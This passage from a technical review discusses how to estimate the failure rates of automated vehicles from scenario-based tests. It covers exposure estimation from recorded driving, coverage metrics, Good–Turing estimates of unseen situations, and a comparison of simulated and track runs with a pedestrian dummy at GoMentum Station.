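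Weighting cannot correct for a situation that occurs in reality but never in the tests. If no run has fog, the estimate leaves out failures in fog and will be too low, and this won't be visible in the results. Long runs are also a problem, because the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 13,800, and a few such runs can dominate the average. Liu and colleagues limit this by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, the one most likely to collide with the ego according to a model of human driving. All the others drive naturally, so their ratios are 1.

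The formula also needs both p and q. An OpenSCENARIO DSL model contains no p, and a constraint solver usually gives no q for the solution it returns. VerifAI's adaptive search changes q as it learns, so a tester who wants a failure rate from it would have to record the probability with which it chose each value. Even then, the estimate's accuracy depends on p, which has to come from outside the test.

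### Estimating exposure from recorded driving

Recorded traffic is the most direct source for p. The method in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) starts with 63 hours of driving. Twenty people drove a prescribed route, mostly on motorways, in a car with three radars and a camera. The researchers searched the data for braking scenarios, in which a vehicle ahead slowed down, and cut-ins, in which a vehicle changed lane and ended up directly ahead. They found 1,150 braking scenarios and 289 cut-ins, or about 18 and 4.6 an hour.

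They described each braking scenario with 53 numbers: the acceleration of the vehicle ahead at 50 moments, the duration, its initial speed and the initial time gap to the car behind. That is too many for estimating a joint distribution from about a thousand examples. A common shortcut is to assume a simple curve for the speed, such as part of a sine wave, and keep only a few parameters. De Gelder and colleagues instead used singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns along which the recorded scenarios vary most. It approximates each scenario x as

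x ≈ μ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c_d u_d,

where μ is the average scenario, the u's are patterns shared by all scenarios, and the c's are the few numbers that distinguish one scenario from another. Before this step, they rescaled the data so that the 50 accelerations together counted as much as each of the other three numbers. Four patterns explained 90.4% of the variation. The approximation smooths the braking curves, but it reproduced the average deceleration, duration, initial speed and time gap well even for the five scenarios that required the hardest braking.

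Kernel density estimation then approximates the joint density of the four remaining numbers by placing a small bell curve around each recorded scenario and averaging the curves. The method generates a new scenario by varying one that the drivers met. It picks a recorded scenario at random, adds a little normally distributed noise to its four numbers and converts them back into a braking curve.

To check whether the results were representative, the researchers estimated the density from 80% of the scenarios and kept the other 20% for testing. They compared the generated and test scenarios using the Wasserstein distance. If each set is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other. On this measure alone, simply replaying the training scenarios does well, although it adds no variety. Their score therefore includes a penalty for being closer to the training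 data than to the test data:

score = D(test, generated) + 0.25 × [D(test, generated) − D(training, generated)].

The new method scored 0.84 and replaying the training data scored 0.97, where lower is better. The researchers also tested the score on artificial data from a known distribution. For cut-ins, the penalty raised the score's correlation with the true distance from 0.82 to 0.99.

### Why separate distributions for speed and gap are not enough

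De Gelder and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of generated and real traffic because it checked the distributions of speed and gap separately. Both distributions can match while the combinations of speed and gap are wrong. Suppose half of all real cars drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, and the other half at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres. A program that draws speed and gap independently reproduces both distributions exactly, but a quarter of its cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, which none of the real cars do.

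The car from the lorry example reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². If the lorry brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops in time in both of the real combinations of speed and gap. At 30 m/s with a 15-metre gap, a combination that occurs only in the program, the car needs 105 metres to stop and has only 90. A quarter of the program's runs therefore end in a collision, when the true figure is zero.

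In the recorded data, dependence between the numbers describing a scenario mattered for braking but not for cut-ins. When de Gelder and colleagues treated the four numbers for braking as independent, the score worsened from 0.84 to 0.99. Treating the three numbers for cut-ins as independent improved the score slightly, from 1.30 to 1.28. Singular value decomposition had already removed the linear correlation between these numbers, and 231 training examples were probably too few to learn any subtler dependence. The choice of parameters made more difference, as the sine-wave description of braking scored no better than 2.31 with any of their density estimates.

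### Why rare events are the weakest part

Recordings give good estimates of how often common events happen, but poor estimates for rare ones. With 289 cut-ins, the random error in their estimated frequency is only about 6%. But if 63 hours of driving contain no emergency braking, it could still happen as often as once every 21 hours, at 95% confidence. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with importance sampling, their method is unlikely to generate an emergency stop or a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain none. Beyond the most extreme recorded scenario, the estimated density follows the tail of the chosen bell curve, so its shape there depends more on the method than on the traffic.

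The representativeness score would hardly reveal such a gap. Suppose a generator replaces the most extreme 0.1% of scenarios with ordinary ones five standard deviations away. This adds only about 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 to the distance, no more than the random error that de Gelder and colleagues allow for in their scores. Yet many of the failures may happen in that 0.1%, and importance weighting depends on p being accurate there.

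The frequencies also depend on who was driving. A cautious automated car that leaves a longer gap may meet more cut-ins than the 20 drivers did. When other agents react to the ego, de Gelder and colleagues suggest estimating the parameters of a driver model instead of a complete trajectory, so that the simulation determines how often such encounters arise.

### Crash records, traffic rules and expert judgement

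Crash records contain the events that ordinary recordings lack, but not the uneventful encounters needed for comparison. If 20% of crashes follow a cut-in, cut-ins may be common and mostly harmless, or rare and very dangerous. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, describe crash records as a mixture of reports, videos and reconstructed trajectories, with only a small part complete enough to train a generator. They therefore keep a small library of reconstructed crashes and adapt the most relevant one to each new traffic scene. A model interprets the scene and chooses what kind of crash to create, taking into account how often each type occurs in reality.

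They also found that in crashes produced by two earlier generators, the adversary's car usually kept accelerating until impact, whereas real drivers mostly braked in the last few seconds. Such collisions would be harder for a planner to avoid than real ones. The more realistic set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes roughly follows the real mix of crash types, but a planner's collision rate on it applies only to situations that are already dangerous.

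Liu and colleagues combine crash statistics with ordinary driving data. They give each simulated driver a probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjust the probabilities of the human errors in rounds, by a factor of between a half and two each time, until the mix of simulated crash types is close to the real one. This lets the simulation produce crashes that its driving data did not contain. However, different combinations of errors could produce the same mix, so a good match does not show that each error has the right probability.

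Traffic rules describe situations but not how often they occur. In *TARGET*, Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to translate 98 rules from the Texas driver's handbook into a simple scenario language, and 90 of the translations were entirely correct. Their extended version of CARLA could represent 54 of the rules, from which they made 217 scenarios. About 90% of these ran normally, and for most rules, students who watched a sample of the scenarios judged that they mostly or totally matched the rule. The scenarios exposed around 700 errors in four driving systems, such as failing to stop at stop signs. But a rule about giving way does not indicate how often another car has priority, or how often drivers ignore the rule. When a rule mentions fog, the tool sets the fog density to 0.5 by default, and it finds starting positions by searching the map.

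Experts can estimate the frequency of events that nobody has recorded, such as a lorry losing its load. Under the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, they traditionally rate exposure, severity and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm). These ratings are qualitative and subjective. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder (2022) calculates all three from data instead. Where only expert estimates exist, a tester can at least report a range of failure rates. If one expert estimates that sudden cut-ins occur in 1% of encounters and another estimates 3%, the failure rate of system A is between 0.2% and 0.4%.

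### Scenario programs written by language models

Language models can also write complete scenario programs from plain-language descriptions. These programs may run without matching their descriptions, and those that do match may still have unrealistic probabilities.

Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, compared 13 large and small models on 30 descriptions. They point out that a Scenic file containing only comments would compile. One of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a simulation for 83% of the descriptions, the highest share of any model, but many of those simulations left out key elements or added unwanted ones. GPT-4o produced a simulation for 70%, but the 11 experts who watched the results rated it highest, at 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the reference programs. The five models the experts rated earned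 67% of the available points on easy descriptions and 24% on hard ones.

Bauerfeind and colleagues also measured how closely the text of each generated program resembled the reference. Averaged over all descriptions, the similarity scores agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking of the models, but for individual programs the correlation was at most about 0.35. Text similarity is especially poor for checking probabilities. Changing a speed range from `Range(5, 12)` to `Range(5, 42)` alters one character and barely changes the similarity, but would make most of the cars faster than any in the original.

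In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a Scenic program piece by piece. The model writes code for the road layout first, then the ego vehicle, the other objects and finally the restrictions. At each step it receives the code so far and three similar examples from a library. They tested this method on 123 descriptions from crash typologies, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA driving competition. For the programs that ran, a human evaluator scored how well each part of the scenario matched the description. They compared the method with two earlier ones, ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code, and NL2Scenic, by Bauerfeind and colleagues. All three used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

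| Method | Programs that ran | Average match among those that ran | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| NL2Scenic | 16% | 67% | 11% |

The combined score is the product of the other two columns, so 58% is not the share of programs that were entirely correct. Chat2Scenic did best on weather and time of day (96%) and the road (91%), and worst on the other road users and objects (58%), which usually matter most in a test. Success rates depend heavily on the descriptions. With GPT-4o, NL2Scenic had produced simulations for 70% of its developers' own test cases, but it did so for only 16% here. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and would probably do better.

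In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes constraints, and a solver finds movements that satisfy them and updates its plan as the ego vehicle drives. The researchers wrote 80 descriptions of encounters between the ego and one other vehicle, 20 for development and 60 for testing. For each description, they also wrote a program that checks the simulation trace for the right routes, interaction and trigger. This is stricter than checking whether the code runs, because a simulation of the wrong manoeuvre fails. The method succeeded more often than a learned traffic model that received the solver's planned positions as targets. In a separate experiment on four scenarios with hand-written constraints, updating the plan during the run raised the success rate by 23%.

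None of these evaluations of language models compared the scenarios' probabilities with real traffic. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure statistical realism and explain that they were not trying to produce the most likely scenarios. That is a reasonable choice for a test distribution.

Some of the probabilities in generated programs come from defaults that a user may never notice. If a description does not clearly specify the weather, Chat2Scenic sets it to a clear noon. A thousand programs generated from such descriptions would therefore contain no rain, and importance weighting could not correct for that. For manoeuvres that appear in recordings, a tester could use the score of de Gelder and colleagues to compare samples from a generated program with real traffic.

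## How coverage is measured, and what a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage figures help find gaps, such as the missing rain in programs that default to a clear noon. Coverage is the share of a set of situations that the tests or recordings contain, so a figure means little until the tester says which set. The set may be the parameter space stated in a scenario file, the whole operational design domain, or everything that happened in some recorded traffic. A test series can score 100% on one and poorly on another. For example, tests of the cut-in scenario can include every speed and gap the file permits, but the file has no tunnels, which may be part of the design domain, and no motorcycles riding between lanes, which may appear in the recordings.

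### Counting buckets in OpenSCENARIO DSL

For the parameter space, OpenSCENARIO DSL has a command called `cover`. An author could add it to the earlier cut-in like this:

```
extend cut_in:
    var ego_speed: speed = sample(sut.vehicle.speed, @change_lane.start)
    cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10, target: 50)
    cover(speeds_and_gap, items: [ego_speed, other_speed, gap])
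```

The second line saves the ego's speed when the lane change starts. Without it, the tool would by default take the speed at the end of the scenario, after the ego has reacted. The third line divides the speeds into 12 buckets, each 10 km/h wide, and sets a target of 50 values per bucket. According to ASAM's *Coverage*, a bucket is complete once the tests have produced that many.

The last line is a cross, which counts every combination of the ego's speed and two other items defined the same way. If each item has 12 buckets, the cross has 12³ = 1,728 cells, and a target of 50 runs per cell requires 86,400 runs. At 100 seconds per simulation, one machine would need 100 days. Adding weather, road type and vehicle type, with four values each, multiplies the total by 64, to about 5.5 million runs, which would take the same machine 17.5 years.

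These totals apply only if the tester can steer each run into a cell that still needs one. If runs fell into the 1,728 cells at random, with equal probability, it would take about 13,900 runs on average to reach every cell at least once. Some cells may also be unreachable, because the ego chooses its own speed. An ego that never exceeds 80 km/h leaves five of the 12 speed buckets empty. The author can exclude those speeds with the argument `ignore`, which is reasonable but raises the coverage percentage without any new tests.

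A cheaper goal is to cover every pair of values. For three variables with 12 buckets each, 144 well-chosen runs contain every pair, but they fill only a twelfth of the 1,728 cells. A failure that needs one particular combination of all three would probably escape them. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage method for simulators that work like learned world models, combines both levels of detail in one figure:

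coverage = α Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair,

where Cov_d is the share of bins filled in dimension d, the weights w_d add up to one, Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs filled, and α sets the balance. With α = 0.5, tests that fill every single bin but only half the pairs score 75%. The dimensions include the type of failure, which has an odd consequence: a system that rarely fails would leave some of those bins empty and lower the score of its own tests.

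Filling a bucket also doesn't show that the ego is safe throughout it. The ego in the earlier example collides when the other car ends its lane change below 64 km/h, but a single run at 68 km/h fills the bucket from 60 to 70 without a collision. Fifty runs at speeds drawn uniformly at random from the bucket would almost certainly find this fault, but if the dangerous range were only 0.2 km/h wide, they would miss it 36% of the time.

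Two tools may report different percentages for the same runs. ASAM's chapter for version 2.2.0 describes a grade as the number of observed buckets divided by the total, so three out of five gives 60%, but it adds that this calculation is not part of the current specification. For a large numerical range, the default is five buckets: the minimum, the maximum and three in between. Five speeds that each fall in a different bucket therefore give 100% by default but 42% with the 12 buckets above. The description of the grade also leaves out the target, so a tool might report 100% after one run in each bucket when the author had asked for 50 runs in each.

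### Covering the design domain

A design domain contains many kinds of scenario, so de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count categories and tags instead of parameter values. A category is a kind of event, such as a cut-in, and a tag is a relevant condition, such as rain. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, their tag-based coverage is

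coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag and category. The minimum prevents a surplus in one place from making up for a gap elsewhere. Suppose a database has 40 cut-ins in rain, 10 at night, 5 braking scenarios in rain and none at night. With n = 10, its coverage is (10 + 10 + 5 + 0) / 40 = 62.5%.

The measure pairs each tag with each category but doesn't pair tags with one another, so a database could score 100% without any scenario set on a rainy night.

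De Gelder and colleagues tried the metric on highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and lorries at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego in turn and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. It fell for larger n because some combinations were rare. For instance, a third vehicle moved to the right only 12 times while the ego was changing lane in front of another vehicle.

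All 18 tags describe the surrounding vehicles, with none for weather, light or road layout. The 100% coverage figure therefore means the recordings are rich in motorway manoeuvres. For a real assessment, the researchers recommend taking the tags from a standardised description of the design domain.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues avoid counting many of these by arranging features in a tree that limits which ones can be combined. Each branch has a condition in temporal logic. For example, a drive counts as being in a junction if the car is on a junction road for at least 80% of the recorded segment. Multiplying and adding along the branches gives the number of possible classes. Their smallest tree has three manoeuvres at junctions, four kinds of stopping rule on single-lane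 roads and four combinations on multi-lane roads, for a total of 11 classes.

They ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA and viewed each from every vehicle's position, which gave 113,767 segments. Coverage of the same segments depended heavily on the tree:

| Features in the tree | Possible classes | Observed classes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, manoeuvre and stopping rule | 11 | 11 | 100% |
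| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 42 | 41 | 98% |
| Road, manoeuvre, stopping rule, traffic density and other road users | 360 | 175 | 49% |
| All of these | 5,040 | 1,338 | 27% |

More simulations of the same kind would raise the lower figures only slowly, because some classes are much more common than others. In the tree of 360 classes, 15 contained three quarters of the segments. The list of missing combinations was more useful than the percentages. A yield sign never occurred together with medium or heavy traffic. Schallau and colleagues traced this to the maps, which had a yield sign at only one junction, on a small side road. Even many more runs on those maps would probably not fill that gap, but one new map might.

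### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Many teams instead measure the share of written requirements they have tested. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviews 26 publications, of which 12 used requirements coverage, 8 used scenario coverage and 6 used situation coverage. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) define situation coverage as the proportion of all situations the software could meet that a test set includes, where a situation is a starting state with rules for how it may develop. They argue for this measure because testers don't test requirements that are missing from the specification. If the specification doesn't mention overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, requirements coverage can reach 100% without such a test.

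One experiment tested whether situation coverage helps to find faults. A simulated car had to reach a target on a small road network. Three distances, including the distance from the start to the target, were each divided into six levels, giving 216 cells. The guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The comparison method ran every random map for the same computing time. The guided method filled about 80% of the cells and random testing filled 36%, but the two were about equally good at finding seven planted faults.

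So more than twice the coverage brought almost no gain. But the experiment made it hard for coverage to show a benefit. Hawkins and Alexander chose faults that were easy to trigger, because the car's own software failed so often that it would have hidden rarer ones, and random maps find easy faults too. All three variables were distances, which may have had little to do with the faults. Hawkins and Alexander expect more benefit for mature software. The result does show that filling more cells doesn't necessarily find more faults, and that the choice of variables may matter more than the percentage.

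Relations between road users may be better variables for measuring coverage. Babikian, Semeráth and Varró (2023), in *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search*, describe a scene by whether one car is ahead of, behind, near or visible to another. They argue that Scenic's limited expressiveness prevents situation coverage from being measured adequately. This claim seems too strong, because they also explain that a tool can derive these relations from any concrete scene, including one Scenic has generated. Their criticism applies better to generating a scene for a particular combination of relations that no test has covered yet. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses counts of past situations to choose new ones, aiming for a nearly uniform spread.

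### The variable that nobody chose

Coverage measures only how thoroughly the chosen variables were tested. Suppose each of the 1,728 cells contains 50 successful runs, all on dry roads. Coverage is 100%, but a car that fails in heavy rain could still get this result. Adding rain as a variable would fix this case, but the same problem would remain for worn lane markings, low sun or an unfamiliar animal. There is no complete list of relevant variables, so coverage can't be calculated as a percentage of everything that might matter.

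Recorded traffic can partly show what a list of scenario categories leaves out, because it contains events that whoever wrote the list may not have thought of. De Gelder and colleagues therefore measure time-based coverage, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. In highD it was about 75%. In the other quarter, the ego vehicle met none of the ten kinds of event, and often no other vehicle at all. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised coverage to 100%. Leaving out that category was harmless, but the same check could reveal dangerous omissions.

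A second measure counts vehicles instead of moments. Every vehicle that came within 10 metres ahead of the ego in the ego's lane had a main part in some scenario. When the distance was extended to 15 metres, a few vehicles did not, mostly because the car in front of the leading car is also close in a traffic jam. Coverage fell sharply when the researchers included neighbouring lanes, because their categories had no role for a vehicle two lanes away. A tester would have to decide whether such a vehicle can matter, for instance by moving into the same gap as the ego.

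Comparing two datasets can also expose gaps in coverage. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) turned each scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record who leads, follows, drives beside or faces whom. They searched the graphs for 18 typical patterns, comparing 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes of random traffic that they simulated in CARLA. A cut-out at a junction, in which the car ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following appeared in 42.3% of the simulated scenes and 31.8% of the real ones.

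They also found gaps within patterns. When a car had one vehicle ahead and another beside it, the simulation had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s. These results describe the traffic their script generated, and a different script could fill the gaps. A count of patterns in the simulated data alone would have recorded the cut-out as present, but only the comparison showed how rare it was.

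The 18 patterns covered 62% of the graphs' nodes, leaving many road users in arrangements that matched none of them. To compare whole scenes without a list of patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network that places similar graphs close together. The network receives only each road user's type, speed, lane changes and presence at a junction, along with the relations and distances between road users, so it cannot distinguish two scenes that differ only in whether it is raining.

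The recordings limit what any data-based measure can reveal. If the drone's software misses a cyclist, that cyclist has no effect on the coverage figure. De Gelder and colleagues call this a lack of completeness, which they distinguish from coverage and have not yet measured. They also point out that very general categories make the check uninformative, since "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" together cover every moment but explain almost nothing. Wrongly detected scenarios also raise the figure. Even full coverage of the design domain leaves out conditions that the car encounters in service but was never intended to handle.

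Developers have begun to ask the same questions about training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a similar measure of which road contexts appear in the data used to train a trajectory planner. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) presents a test framework that could also check whether training sets contain enough real-life scenarios.

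### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Recordings also give a hint about the situations they lack. Suppose 1,000 recorded encounters fall into 60 types, and 20 of those types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at

f₁ / n = 20 / 1,000 = 2%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of encounters. To see why, remove one encounter at random and ask whether its type occurs among the other 999. It doesn't if the type had occurred only once, and that is true of 20 of the 1,000 encounters.

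Ecologists use such estimates for species, and *STADS* (2018) applies the idea to automated software testing. Celin's master's thesis, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (2019), written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, applies it to data from 20 people driving a fixed 46 km route. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 areas, covering three lanes and up to 15 metres ahead and behind, and treated each combination of occupied areas as a type. With at most six vehicles, there are 2,510 possible types.

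The 23,412 observations contained 616 of these arrangements, so coverage was 25%. Because 163 arrangements occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next observation would show a new one was only 163 / 23,412 ≈ 0.7%, even though three quarters of the arrangements were still missing. Which figure matters more depends on how dangerous the rare arrangements are, which neither figure measures.

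Estimating the number of types is much harder than estimating their combined probability. Celin used three methods from ecology, which gave estimates of 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494 types, while the definition allows 2,510. Coverage relative to these estimates would range from 14% to 52%, depending on which one the tester chose.

A type seen once or twice is hardly well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a study of machine learning outside driving, extends the estimate to states with too little data. In Celin's data, 77 arrangements occurred twice and 43 three times. The chance that the next observation is of an arrangement seen fewer than three times is about

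(163 + 2 × 77 + 3 × 43) / 23,412 ≈ 1.9%.

All these estimates assume that observations are independent and drawn from the traffic the car will meet later. Observations from a continuous drive are not independent. If the recorder captures every rare arrangement twice in a row, no type occurs exactly once and the estimated chance of a new type drops to zero. The assumption about later traffic is just as doubtful here, because everyone drove the same route by day in dry weather, so the 0.7% applies only to that route in those conditions. Tests selected for coverage don't meet the assumptions at all. The guided method of Hawkins and Alexander ran at most one map per cell, so the formula would put the chance of a new type at 100%.

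Even with independent draws, small estimates can be unreliable. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. For 1,000 encounters, that allows a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is small next to an estimate of 30% but larger than an estimate of 2%. The error is usually smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can have a small relative error for every possible distribution.

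In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) calculate how many encounters a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing every scenario type, including a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p. When the known types are common, the answer is about 3/p. For an undiscovered type that makes up one encounter in a thousand, their simulation with 15 known types gave 2,991 encounters. For one in 100,000, the 3/p rule gives about 300,000. At 23 encounters an hour, roughly the combined rate of braking scenarios and cut-ins in the 63 hours of driving described earlier, that would take about 13,000 hours.

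The tester still has to decide how rare a type must be before it can be ignored. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists the lack of a stopping rule among the field's open problems. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if very many rare events can each trigger a failure, finding enough of them may be unaffordable. Because people define the types, an estimate of unseen types can also miss a new situation even after it has occurred. In Celin's scheme, a kangaroo on an otherwise empty road would count as an arrangement with no vehicles, a type the recordings already contained.

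## Whether simulated runs match real ones

Even tests covering the whole design domain would show only how the car behaves in simulation. A simulated collision may result from a fault in the car's software or from a difference between simulated and real camera images. A simulator can also hide a fault, which is worse. Fidelity is how closely the model and its simulation match the real world in the ways that matter for the test. It is separate from the accuracy of the program's probabilities, because a simulator could reproduce every run perfectly while the program drew those runs in the wrong proportions.

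The most direct check is to run the same tests in a simulator and with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California, for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

The team drove around part of the site with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and turned the recordings into a three-dimensional copy for the LGSVL simulator. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu. Apollo also drove the simulated car.

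In the Scenic program, the car turns right at a junction and meets a pedestrian who crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The program draws three values uniformly: how long after the car starts moving the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s (4 to 7 metres), and how long the pedestrian hesitates (1 to 3 seconds). The safety rule requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Since the car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its side, the rule keeps the pedestrian's centre only 40 centimetres from the bumper but about a metre and a half from the side.

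VerifAI drew 1,294 tests from the program, and about 2% of them broke the rule. Most of these failures clustered at short walking distances. Others had long start delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track based on their results in simulation: two failures (F), three passes with failures nearby (M, for marginal), and two passes surrounded by other passes (S).

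On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day. The study reports 23 of them:

| Test | Start delay | Walk before hesitating | Hesitation | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach in each track run |
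|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.5 s | 4.5 m | 2.7 s | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| F2 | 11.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.9 s | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m |
| M1 | 8.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.1 s | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 8.8 s | 5.0 m | 2.0 s | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m |
| M3 | 10.0 s | 4.9 m | 1.0 s | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m |
| S1 | 7.6 s | 6.9 m | 2.9 s | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m |
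| S2 | 8.4 s | 6.3 m | 2.5 s | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

The car hit the dummy in the first run of F1. It braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated. In the third run of F2, the centres of the car and the dummy came even closer, to 1.58 metres, without a collision, so the distance between centres is only a rough measure of danger.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find out why six runs were unsafe. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first.

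### What 23 runs can show

Tests that had failed in simulation were run 8 times on the track, and 5 of those runs were unsafe (62.5%). Tests that had passed were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24% to 91% for the unsafe rate and 68% to 99.8% for the safe rate. The simulation results were still informative about safety on the track. If the two were unrelated, there would be less than a 1% chance that at least 5 of the 6 unsafe runs would come from tests that had failed in simulation.

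These calculations treat the runs as independent, although they are repeats of only seven tests. In six of the seven, the car came closest to the dummy on the first run. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so something probably changed after the first runs, perhaps the timing of the person who started the dummy. The true intervals are therefore likely to be even wider.

The percentages also don't give a failure rate for the scenario. The simulator passed 98% of the tests drawn from the program, so even a small share of wrong passes would matter a great deal. If 1 in 15 simulated passes and 5 in 8 simulated failures were unsafe in reality, the real rate would be

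0.98 × 1/15 + 0.02 × 5/8 ≈ 7.8%,

almost four times the simulated rate, and about five in six of the unsafe runs would come from tests that the simulator had passed. The real rate is probably lower than this, because 10 of the 15 runs used marginal tests, which the team had chosen for their closeness to failures. All five runs of S1 and S2 were safe. But five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

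The only wrong pass was in M3, where the simulated distance was 5.85 metres, compared with 5.45 metres in S1. A tester ranking the tests by distance alone would have considered M3 the safer of the two. M3 differed from S1 in that tests with similar values had failed. One case can't establish a rule, but it supports looking at the results of similar tests as well as a test's own result.

The comparison counts only whether each run passed or failed, so a simulated failure can match a real one even if the software failed for different reasons. This matters a lot to someone who wants to repair the software in simulation, because the repair might remove only the cause of the simulated failure. It hardly matters for choosing which tests to run on the track.

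### Measuring the gap between two drives

Part of the difference arose because the dummy did not move exactly as planned. To remove this part, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual delay, walking distance and hesitation from the track recordings and simulated the runs again with those values. They did this for the four runs with accurate GPS logs of the car's path, and repeated each simulation five times with identical settings.

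They compared the paths using two distances. The *Skorokhod distance* measures the worst deviation between two timed paths, after allowing one of them to run slightly early or late. If x(t) and y(t) are the positions at time t, and r is a re-timing that keeps events in order, the distance is

d(x, y) = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

Suppose two cars drive the same path at 8 m/s, one of them a second behind the other. They are always 8 metres apart, but shifting one car's timing by a second makes their motions coincide, so their Skorokhod distance is at most 1. The formula takes the larger of a time in seconds and a length in metres, so a distance of 5 can mean a gap of 5 metres or a delay of 5 seconds.

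*Dynamic time warping* also matches up the moments of two paths, but averages the deviation over the whole drive. Two paths a metre apart throughout have a distance of 1, but the distance is almost 0 if they are a metre apart only for a moment. The average is useful for judging a simulator's general accuracy but is a poor guide to safety, because a collision can depend on half a second of a 30-second drive.

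| Track run | Skorokhod, real to simulated | Skorokhod, simulated to simulated | Time warping, real to simulated | Time warping, simulated to simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3, run 3" | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The label in the second row must be a mistake, since there was no test S3. The run with the collision has the largest gap.

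The simulated car was about a metre from the real one on average, but at the worst moment it was off by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce similar behaviour but not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

Several factors may explain why the simulated and real runs differed. GPS error could have put the real car in a slightly different starting position, and Apollo would not start from the recorded position in the simulator, so the testers had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely. The simulated lidar returned fewer points, and the rendered images differed from real ones. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory,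 which changed its timing.

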